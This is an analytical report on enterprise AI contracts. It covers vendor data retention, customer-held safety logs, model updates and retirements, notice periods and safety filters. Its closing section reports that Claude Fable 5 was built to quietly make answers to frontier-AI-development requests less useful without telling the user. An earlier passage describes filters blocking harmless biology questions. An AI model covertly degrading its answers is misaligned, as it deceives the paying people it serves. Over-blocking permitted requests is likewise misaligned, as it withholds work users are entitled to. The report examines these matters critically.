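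AWS later reversed this arrangement. Under AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood in November, AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days, does any human review itself and shares nothing with Anthropic. Anthropic's contract still entitles it to retain and review content from Bedrock, though it does not currently do so. Some customers may also have left the June setting in place, which authorises sharing with model providers. AWS still accepts that setting and says only that it does not share content "today". It recommends switching to `aws_review`, which permits review by AWS alone.

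### Why customers objected

Microsoft sells Claude models to its cloud customers, but it reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within two days of the release. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported this on 11 June. The block applied to internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, while Microsoft's lawyers studied the retention rule. Other Claude models stayed available because they ran under ZDR, according to the Free Press Journal. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* credits the story to The Verge, so the press accounts may all come from a single report. They describe a precaution during a legal review and do not establish that Microsoft found the rule unacceptable.

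The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it would have had to expose those questions. The insurer has a similar concern about a fraud threshold, which loses its value once the wrong person reads it.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that banks, health-care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That is too sweeping, because the GDPR does not prohibit a processor from keeping data for 30 days on a customer's instructions. Anthropic also lets American health-care customers use Covered Models with standard retention under its health-privacy agreement.

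Anthropic's account of its talks with customers is more convincing. Many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. A company that lets another vendor store its data must also notify its customers and update contracts. A single disputed claim file containing its lawyers' advice might be enough to keep the insurer on an older model.

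Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that the new models can also reach a customer less visibly, because any software supplier can switch to one overnight. If the insurer's claims software runs on Claude, the supplier decides whether to move to Fable 5 and accept data retention. As with training, the insurer would depend on its contract with the supplier to refuse the change, or even to learn of it.

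### Moving the logs to the customer's cloud

OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with ZDR in the meantime.

Under EFS, the insurer's prompts and the model's answers go into a storage account that the insurer controls, encrypted with the insurer's keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The insurer's security team looks up the flagged transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). Customer-owned storage, customer-managed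 keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the host runs the detection, and the data never leave the host's environment.

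OpenAI's design is similar. Content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or, in a version still in development in August, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems send OpenAI the type and severity of the suspected activity, but not the content. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that until that paper appeared, outsiders could not check how the system traces patterns while keeping the text hidden from OpenAI's staff.

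Both designs keep people at the vendor from reading the content, but the vendor's software can still read it. A program has to decrypt a claim file to search it, wherever the file is stored. DeepLearning.AI's comparison makes this distinction and adds that neither company had published an independent audit.

The order of events suggests that commercial pressure mattered, though it doesn't show exactly how. According to DeepLearning.AI's comparison, Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that it might lose business unless other vendors adopted one too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it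 in the revenue".

OpenAI's preview probably did not prompt Anthropic to design EFS, because Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plan just one day later and Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers. The preview may have affected the timing of the announcement or the offer of interim ZDR, but no public evidence separates its influence from that of the customers.

### A broken commitment or a new product?

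According to Forrester, the June rule overrides existing agreements, so a company that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR) and then used Fable 5 would void that agreement for the traffic concerned, with no way to opt out. The contract supports this reading. Anthropic's Covered Models clause "supersedes any modified retention commitments (e.g., ZDR)", and there would be nothing to supersede if those commitments had never covered new models. A customer that negotiated ZDR for the API in 2024 knew that the available models would change every few months and would naturally have expected the promise to cover later ones too.

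On the opposite reading, Anthropic could set conditions on Fable 5 because no customer had a right to the model and Anthropic could have kept it to itself. Older Claude models kept their existing terms, both with Anthropic directly and on Bedrock, so an insurer that did nothing on 9 June lost no existing access or protection that day. A customer's earlier choice of ZDR also stayed in force, since a ZDR workspace blocked the new model instead of quietly starting to store content.

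The second reading is right about content already sent and tools already running, but the first is right about what customers had been led to expect from later models. That expectation affects investment. An insurer might have paid for a privacy review, connections to its claims system and staff training because it expected to upgrade to each new Claude model under ZDR. After June it had to choose between the newest model and ZDR. The older models will also eventually be retired, so a promise limited to them loses value even if nobody amends it.

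This differed from a typical hold-up because Anthropic did not demand payment for restoring ZDR, promised to use the stored data only for safety, and lost business. The effect on a cautious customer could still be much the same, because a customer that has seen a later clause override one privacy commitment has less reason to build around the next one.

The older exception for combating misuse reads as if it were meant for particular cases, and keeping every request from every customer would have stretched it. With the express clause, Anthropic did not need to argue that the exception already allowed the new rule. The clause is also broader than Anthropic's practice so far. By November Anthropic had designated six models, all versions of Fable and Mythos from the 5 series, but the clause is not limited to new releases. If Anthropic designated a model already in use, it could hardly describe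 the change as new terms for a new product.

### Who holds which right

The arrangements in place since June split control over storage and inspection into several rights. The table assumes that an EFS customer has turned on all three options.

| Right | June rule, buying directly from Anthropic | EFS (public beta) | Private Safety Processing (August preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the record | Anthropic | Customer | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
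| Encryption keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer |
| Running the detection | Anthropic | Anthropic; Amazon or Google on their platforms | OpenAI |
| Reading flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Suspending or restricting the customer | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

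Customers gained the most control over who holds the data. Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, says its logs stay in its own environment while Anthropic "operates the detection". But with custody, the insurer must also secure a store of claim files that did not exist under plain zero data retention (ZDR), and if a hacker copies them from its cloud account, it must explain the breach to policyholders.

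The encryption key gives the insurer limited control. The insurer could presumably withdraw the key to stop the detection software from reading its files, but Anthropic could then refuse to serve the model. The key therefore gives the insurer a right to leave, but no say in what the software looks for while the insurer remains a customer. If the detection rules changed, ordinary arson claims could start to trigger alerts.

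Under the June rule, Anthropic's human reviewers could read a flagged file and judge it themselves. With EFS, the insurer's security team has the transcripts and Anthropic depends on its report. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic keeps the formal authority to suspend the insurer, but the security team has much of the real authority because it knows the facts. This arrangement is sensible if a thief has stolen the insurer's API key, because the insurer wants to catch the thief too. It is weaker if the insurer itself is misusing the model, since it would be investigating its own conduct.

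OpenAI's version creates a different problem for an honest customer, because OpenAI can act on the signal alone. To appeal, the customer can investigate in its own systems and choose whether to share the relevant content. If an alert about arson files led to a restriction, the insurer might have to show OpenAI the files or argue its case without the best evidence.

Anthropic also decides who receives these protections. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that filling in the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, among other customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months discussing who holds the data and the keys, and when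 a human may look at the data. A regional insurer took no part in those talks, and the June rule still applies to it if Anthropic finds it ineligible.

The interim ZDR is more precarious than the commitments that the June clause superseded. It covers only a customer's "own internal business applications", which probably includes a claims tool for the insurer's staff but might not include a chatbot for policyholders. Suppliers of software built on Claude may extend it to their own eligible customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic "may modify or withdraw the arrangement", and misuse is only one possible reason. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for the interim ZDR on Bedrock only until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will again keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier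 has flagged.

The beta label on EFS may also limit Anthropic's liability. Under its service-specific terms, Anthropic provides beta services "as-is" and caps its liability for them at $1,000 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Unless customers sign separate terms for EFS, an insurer that lost money because of a fault in the monitoring could recover very little.

### Courts and creditors

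A court can change what happens to stored content without the consent of the customer or the vendor. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased, as evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit. Among business customers, the order covered ChatGPT Team and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR, whose data OpenAI said it had never held. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

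An API customer that relied on deletion after 30 days lost that protection for more than four months because of a lawsuit to which it was not a party. It probably had no claim against OpenAI, because OpenAI's deletion promises exclude content it must keep by law. Zero data retention (ZDR) protected customers better because OpenAI had no records to preserve.

It is less clear how courts would treat logs held by the customer. In American federal lawsuits, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and many courts treat a legal right to obtain a document as control. Someone suing Anthropic would have trouble getting it to produce logs in the insurer's account if Anthropic had no right to demand copies, but could try to subpoena the insurer. A policyholder who sued the insurer over a rejected claim could also ask for everything the model had written about the claim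 in the past 30 days.

If a vendor becomes insolvent, its creditors and a buyer can also influence what happens to customer data. Character.AI, a consumer companion service, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. Character.AI said user data would transfer with the platform, except that of users under 18.

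US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information where the bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids its transfer, but only if individuals provided the information to obtain something for personal or household use. It would not cover a business customer's data, such as an insurer's claim files. The insurer would have to rely on its ownership of the content and on the confidentiality clause. If the failed vendor breached that clause, the insurer might have only a damages claim against a company that could not pay. Logs in the insurer's own cloud account would not be among the vendor's assets.

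## Model updates, substitution and retirement

A vendor can change the outputs a customer receives without altering the customer's content. Contracts tend to call any such change an "update", but the word can mean four different acts: changing the settings around a model snapshot, pointing an alias to a new snapshot, serving a different model under a name that looked fixed, and retiring a snapshot.

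### Four kinds of update

| Act | Example | What the customer can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the settings around a snapshot | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort in Claude Code | The model name stays the same, so only an announcement or repeated tests reveal it |
| Pointing an alias to a new snapshot | OpenAI moves `chat-latest` | The changelog, and often the version name returned with each answer |
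| Serving another model under a dated name | Google answers requests for a March version of Gemini with a May version | The returned version name, if the seller reports it accurately; otherwise only tests |
| Retiring a snapshot | OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o | An email, a notice on a web page and finally an error message |

A customer that chooses an alias accepts some change, though perhaps not every kind. In early 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, under the same name, to make its answers "more measured and grounded in tone". If the home insurer's claims tool had used that model to write to policyholders, the tone of the letters would have changed without the insurer's approval. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle changes in a model's responses may affect workflows.

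An alias does not necessarily outlive the snapshot it points to. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its dated snapshot shut down, and whether switching to the alias was a safe way to migrate. OpenAI's deprecations page lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026, so switching was not a safe way to migrate.

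On Microsoft's Azure, customers call a model through a deployment name they choose, and Microsoft can upgrade the model behind that name. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before it retired the model there. An automatic upgrade avoids an outage, but the customer's tool may make mistakes that nobody is looking for if it hasn't been tested on the new model.

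### Notice periods

All five vendors let customers ask for a fixed version of at least some models, but eventually retire those versions. They differ mainly in how much warning they promise.

| Vendor | Minimum notice before retirement | Main exception or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants | Previews may get about two weeks; safety or compliance concerns can shorten any period |
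| Anthropic (2025) | 60 days for publicly released models | No performance warranty for the successor |
| Google Cloud (2025) | Twelve months before ending a service or material function | No notice required if Google substitutes something materially similar |
| Microsoft Azure (2025) | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | Some models go straight to retirement, without a period in which only new customers are excluded |
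| Amazon Bedrock (2025) | Six months | Applies to the model's presence on Bedrock, not to the same model elsewhere |

Google's twelve months looks the most generous, but its exception could cover almost any retirement, since vendors will usually describe a newer model as at least similar to the old one. Some customers may also be refused a model before its published shutdown date. A developer complained in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that Google refused the model to newly created projects, although its documentation still gave 16 October 2026 as the shutdown date. An insurer that set up a separate project for a new region could have been refused the model there while its existing project kept access.

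The host's retirement schedule can matter more than the developer's. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but standard deployments on Azure ran until 31 March, according to a reply to Patel (2026) on Microsoft's support forum.

Vendors make firmer promises about uptime. Compute Law Blog reports that Amazon and Google must give 90 days' notice of adverse changes to their service level agreements, and that Microsoft fixes those terms for the initial contract period. Such agreements measure whether the service responds, so a vendor would comply even if its model misread half the invoices, as long as it answered every request promptly.

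### OpenAI's five-day exit

OpenAI's standard agreement lets customers terminate after some updates. Under the May 2025 text, if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to give thirty days' written notice of termination. The right does not cover beta or evaluation features. The version dated 1 January 2026 keeps both periods, according to extracts ConductAtlas captured in August.

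The test is whether the functionality of "the Services" has fallen, and the clause does not mention the customer's own use of them. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on typed invoices from 92% to 96% but lowers it on handwritten ones from 90% to 75%. If 95% of invoices across all customers are typed, average accuracy rises from about 92% to 95%. But accuracy would fall from about 90% to 79% for an insurer whose plumbers write four out of five invoices by hand. OpenAI would have no obvious reason to call this a material reduction, and might not know it had happened.

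The five-day window opens only if OpenAI sends the email. If it doesn't, the insurer could claim that it should have, but would have to prove a material breach and give OpenAI thirty days to cure it. The clause also does not require OpenAI to send the email before the update takes effect. A customer that receives the email must decide within a week whether to end the whole agreement, and properly comparing two models on real claims could easily take longer.

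Leaving may also be expensive. The agreement makes minimum commitments non-cancellable unless the law or the agreement specifically permits cancellation. Under the May 2025 text, unpaid commitments fall due on termination "except for a termination by Customer for cause". So if the insurer leaves after a harmful update with $120,000 of its commitment unpaid, whether it owes that sum depends on whether the termination is "for cause".

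The agreement does not define the phrase. The insurer could argue that OpenAI caused the termination by removing functionality, and that a right to leave is worth little if the customer must still pay for the whole term. OpenAI could reply that cause means only the grounds in the agreement's termination clause, such as an uncured breach. It could add that the agreement expressly provides for a refund when OpenAI ends the contract over an infringement claim, while the update clause does not mention money. OpenAI's reading fits the text slightly better, but the insurer has a real chance because California courts can interpret unclear terms against the drafter.

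It is unclear whether the standard text now in force still makes unpaid commitments fall due on termination. ConductAtlas's extracts show that minimum commitments remain non-cancellable, but they do not include the sentence about termination. The US government version of April 2026 drops that sentence, and in it OpenAI agreed to a pro rata refund if it discontinues contracted services. A commercial customer should check its own copy for the sentence before signing a large commitment, and could ask for the government's refund clause.

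Retiring a snapshot may not count as a material reduction, since OpenAI can point to a more capable successor. The insurer's best counterargument would involve a fine-tuned model, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model. GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January 2027, eight days after self-serve customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs. An insurer that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own claims would lose that model and could not train a replacement on the self-serve platform. It would lose a function and a relationship-specific investment as well as a familiar model.

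### Claude Code's reasoning effort

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic changed the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. At higher effort, the model works longer before answering, which usually improves the answer but uses more computing power. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, explains that high effort sometimes took so long that the application appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks.

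Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the change on 7 April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". It has not published a figure for how much quality fell.

Two later changes also made Claude Code worse. On 26 March, to cut the cost of resuming old sessions, Anthropic began deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour of inactivity. A bug made the deletion repeat at every turn afterwards, so the model kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it instructed the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

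None of the three changes altered the model's weights, so Anthropic kept its promise not to alter a snapshot. According to Anthropic, direct API customers were unaffected, because Claude Code sets its own effort level when it calls the API and other customers set theirs. The changes did affect the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, so the insurer's claims tool would have been affected only if its programmers had built it on that SDK.

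Accounts differ on whether customers received fair notice. AI Equilibrium's *The Shifting Specification*, a newsletter issue from April, calls the lower default effort level "silent" and says it did not appear in the regular release notes. Anthropic says it explained the change in a dialog inside the product. A programmer might dismiss that dialog without their employer's technology managers hearing of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users could adjust the effort level, but Pro plan subscribers using the desktop application or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, could not change the default.

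A clause like OpenAI's would probably not have helped, because Anthropic had not removed any function. It had only changed the default effort level, which most users kept, and high effort was still available in Claude Code. Anthropic voluntarily reset subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

### A dated name that led to another model

On 6 May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) presented it as an early release of a model with better coding abilities. Customers who had chosen the March preview by its date also got the new one. According to 9to5Google, Google explained that the March version "now points to the most recent version" and that developers did not need to do anything.

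Developers objected to the substitution on Google's forum, in a thread called *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One had requested `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` and received a truncated answer. They spent hours looking for a fault in their own code before finding that the response's model version field read `05-06`. Google had therefore disclosed the substitution in every response, but customers would see it only if they checked that field.

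The redirection did not apply to Vertex AI, where the March version was still available, according to a user in another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*. Google later also redirected the May version to `gemini-2.5-pro`, as a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirms.

The evidence of harm is anecdotal. One user who summarised legal texts found that the June version scored far better than the May version on benchmarks but left out facts that trigger liability. Techzine reported that a victim-support app also had problems, and that Google knew of the complaint. Neither account includes a controlled comparison, though the legal user described the kind of error that would worry an insurer.

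Google's best defence is that it labelled the model a preview. A product manager for the Gemini API wrote in *Massive Regression*, another forum thread, that the company releases previews to gather feedback and improve them until one is ready for general release. Customers who want stability should not build on a preview. But the name also contained a date, which developers could reasonably take to identify one particular model. Google could have returned an error instead of serving a different model under the same name. That would have stopped some applications but made clear what had changed.

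Substitution is harder to detect when a customer buys through a reseller. ModelsLab, itself a vendor, writes that Google shut down its Gemini 3 Pro preview on 9 March 2026 with eleven days' notice. James writes in *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?* that he later paid the reseller Vercel for that model and suspected from his own benchmarks that he was getting Gemini 3.1 Pro. A representative replied that many customers had been relying on the model. The benchmarks are weak proof, but a customer in James's position had little other evidence.

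### The retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After protests it restored the model for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with fifteen days' notice. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work. Subscribers protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

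OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu customers extra time, until 3 April, to use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, and made no changes to the API for the time being.

The API retirement is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that two remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. In November, the policy on the same page still promised at least six months' notice for generally available models. OpenAI may consider these models an exception, but it does not say so on the page. It gave the full six months' notice for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

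The timing was especially awkward for customers that had chosen a replacement cautiously. An insurer using the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which closed on 23 October, might have moved to the August 2024 snapshot because it was the closest match. Nine days before the May snapshot closed, the insurer would have learned that the August snapshot had three months left.

Customers may have less time to test a replacement model than the full notice period, because the vendor can change its recommendation before the period ends. Forum users discussing the GPT-5 shutdown quoted OpenAI's recommended replacement as GPT-5.5, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer that began testing the recommended model as soon as it received notice therefore tested one that OpenAI later stopped recommending, while a customer that waited had less time to test.

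A six-month minimum notice period is also a weaker promise on a documentation page than in an order form. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to the documentation, so a customer could argue that shorter notice breaches the warranty. OpenAI could answer that the policy describes how it plans retirements, not how the services perform. The liability cap would limit any damages.

### Why contracts rarely specify quality

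A clause that simply required the model to stay as good as it was on the day of signing would be hard to enforce, though it is easy to write and the insurer might prefer it. One reason is that the same model can answer the same question differently twice, so a few bad answers don't prove that it has got worse.

Suppose the model reads 90% of invoices correctly and an update lowers this to 87%, a drop about as large as the one Anthropic found in its broader tests. If the insurer checks 200 invoices before the update and 200 different ones after it, chance alone will often produce a gap that big. The insurer would need about 1,800 invoices each time to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same invoices both times would reduce the number needed, but somebody would still have to establish the right answer for each.

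Published benchmarks are a poor substitute because they test other people's tasks. Afridi and colleagues list fragile benchmarks and sensitivity to prompt wording among the problems that persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-5. A replacement model can therefore score higher in general but do worse with instructions the insurer spent months adjusting to the old model. A private test set written into the contract would fit the insurer's task better, but the insurer would have to run the tests through the vendor's service, and a vendor that recognised them could tune the model to pass.

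The vendor also holds most of the evidence. AI Equilibrium points out that a typical customer's logs record the request and the answer but not the effort setting, the routing decision or the exact weights used. Zero data retention (ZDR) makes a dispute harder still, because the vendor has no transcripts to search and everything depends on the customer's own records.

Anthropic had difficulty diagnosing the faults even with full access to its own systems. It began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from ordinary user feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the faults, and it took more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. An arbitrator working from two expert reports and a few hundred transcripts would find diagnosis much harder.

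Customers can at least test the model regularly. Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) recommends this, but warns that such tests find a change only after the model has made decisions. It also suggests that companies selling AI-based software describe changes in behaviour in their contracts as a natural characteristic of AI systems, not as a breach of warranty. If the insurer bought its claims software from such a company, both the software supplier and the model vendor might disclaim responsibility for the same fault.

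### Cost-cutting and unspecified quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should hire a private contractor and when it should use its own employees. It assumes that a contract can fix the price of a service but cannot fully describe its quality. The contractor can cut costs without permission, even when this lowers quality, as long as it respects the letter of the contract, and it keeps the saving. To be paid for better quality, it must renegotiate and share the gain. It therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality. The main example is prisons, where a contractor might save money by hiring less experienced guards.

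The same argument applies to an AI vendor. Suppose the vendor can spend $25,000 to find a way of running a model on less computing power. The method would save the vendor $50,000 but cost its customers $30,000 in extra errors. The combined benefit of $20,000 is less than the cost of the search, but the vendor goes ahead because it keeps the full $50,000.

If the vendor needed its customers' consent and they split the benefit equally, it would receive $10,000 and drop the idea. Requiring consent can also prevent worthwhile changes. If the errors cost only $10,000, the combined benefit would be $40,000 and the search would be worthwhile, but the vendor's half would be $20,000, less than it spent. The vendor should control such decisions if the savings are large and the harm is small, but nobody can reliably measure the harm.

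The lower effort default looks like a case of this kind, but the evidence on motive is thin. AI Equilibrium attributes the change to the cost of computing, citing Anthropic's heavy spending. Anthropic attributes it to long waits, and adds that medium effort made users' allowances last longer. Both could be true. The vendor's incentive also depends on pricing. Under a flat subscription, the vendor profits from any reasoning it saves. When customers pay by the token, the small unit of text by which vendors bill, the vendor can instead profit from using more. *Relying on LLMs is nearly impossible when AI vendors keep changing things* (2026), a May column, warns that vendors then gain from background changes that make customers buy more tokens.

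Two differences make the problem milder for AI than for prisons. A vendor can sell an improvement as a new model at a higher price, so it doesn't have to renegotiate with each customer to profit from better quality. Customers, unlike prisoners, can also leave. Anthropic reversed the effort default within five weeks, after complaints from programmers who could see at once that their code was worse. Customers put less pressure on vendors when errors stay hidden. For example, an insurer that underpays one claim in fifty because of a changed setting may not find out until a policyholder sues.

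### What it costs to keep an old model

Vendors have good reasons not to keep every model available unchanged. A model must occupy memory on expensive processors to answer requests, and it runs cheaply only when many customers share those processors. If a model costs $40,000 a month to keep available, that is $100 each for 400 customers, but $10,000 each when only four remain. OpenAI explained its 2026 shutdowns as a way to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models, in a notice that customers reproduced in *Deprecation notice*.

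Freezing a model also preserves its weaknesses. If attackers find a prompt that makes a snapshot reveal confidential instructions, the vendor can add a filter around the model but cannot correct the weights without creating a new version. Customers also would not want to forbid every change to the surrounding software, because some changes are repairs. OpenAI's September repair of its image-encoding fault changed how two models behaved under the same names, and so did Anthropic's repair of the deletion bug. A contract that allowed fixes but banned other changes would need someone to decide which changes were fixes, and in most cases only the vendor would know enough to do so.

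Computing costs are a weaker reason to refuse an extension if the customer will pay them. OpenAI states on its deprecations page that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team. A separate copy also avoids the veto problem. However, OpenAI doesn't publish a price or promise the option to any customer. A customer that waits for the retirement notice before asking will have to negotiate after it has built its integration and with a fixed deadline.

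## Safety filters and who can change them

A vendor can tighten or loosen its safety filters while the model's name and weights stay the same, so a customer that persuades its vendor to keep an old model running may not keep the old filters. Anthropic changed its filters this way at least three times in the two months after it released Claude Fable 5.

### Policy, filter and enforcement

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a service, including any limits on military use, while a filter acts on individual requests and answers. Enforcement is the action a vendor takes against a customer it believes has broken the policy, such as suspending the customer's account.

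Safety filters can miss requests that a usage policy forbids and block requests that it allows. The home insurer could break OpenAI's rule against inferring private information from images for months without triggering a filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), even though asking how a vaccine works broke none of the company's rules.

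A block usually affects one request, whereas enforcement can remove a whole product. OpenAI may take down a custom GPT, such as one built from the insurer's claims manual, "at any time for any reason without notice". Anthropic appears to need to give thirty days' notice before adding a rule to its usage policy, but it can retune a filter overnight.

### Which filters customers can adjust

Vendors give customers the most control over filters for offensive content. In 2025 Google and Microsoft both let customers choose how strictly to screen for hate speech and sexual content. If an insurer sets such a filter too loosely, this mainly affects its own staff and policyholders. Vendors keep more control over filters meant to protect the wider public, such as those against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

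| Vendor | Customer can adjust | Needs the vendor's approval | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (autumn 2026) | What happens after a block | Looser cybersecurity and biology filters | Filters on copying the model and on developing frontier AI models |
| OpenAI (2025) | Strictness of moderation for its image model; use of a separate moderation tool | A less restricted GPT-5 for vetted life-science institutions | Other built-in safeguards |
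| Google (2025) | Thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexual and dangerous content on the Gemini API | The weakest filter setting for its Imagen image models | Blocks on core harms, such as endangering children |
| Microsoft Azure (2025) | Thresholds for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Switching those filters off | Refusals trained into the model |
| Amazon Bedrock (2025) | Optional filters that the customer adds | Depends on the model's maker | Automated abuse detection; safeguards inside each model |

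Customers using Fable 5 decide what happens after a block but not whether the safety filter triggers, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The Claude apps switch the conversation to an Opus model by default, but users can choose to pause it instead. On the API, the request fails with a code identifying the filter unless the developer has set up a fallback, as Anthropic explains in its billing guide.

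The filters check everything the model reads, including attached files. The insurer's claims tool might lose access to Fable 5 halfway through a claim because someone attached a toxicology report after a house fire. The insurer might also pay for the refusal, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before any answer. It does not charge for requests that its cybersecurity filter stops at that point. Anthropic says charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters, and that it charges only where it makes the fewest mistakes.

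Customers with a legitimate need can apply for looser filters through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval doesn't cover every model. For example, the cyber programme excludes Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic also uses unspecified "account trust signals" to refine the filters on its Opus models, so the same request might pass for one customer but not another.

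The filter a customer gets can also depend on where it buys the model. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter on 6 August, it made the change first on its own platforms, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow. For a time, two insurers using the same model could have had different filters.

A customer that loosens a filter can also lose OpenAI's indemnity against intellectual property claims, which lapses if the customer or its end users disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature. This condition applies to both the API and ChatGPT Enterprise. If one of the insurer's employees ignored a citation feature while drafting a brochure and a publisher later sued over copied text, the insurer could lose the indemnity.

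The word "relevant" should limit the condition, since a violence filter has nothing to do with copying. The condition still gives OpenAI influence over settings that it nominally leaves to the customer.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In the Claude apps, a flagged request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

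A separate safeguard covered requests for help developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user. The original system card, Anthropic's description of the model's testing and safeguards, listed ways Anthropic could do this, such as modifying the prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training (quoted in Willison, 2026).

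Anthropic argued that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, which would mean the safeguard only enforced an existing rule. But a customer that breaks a rule normally finds out when the vendor refuses a request or suspends the account. Here the customer would have unknowingly kept paying for answers that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

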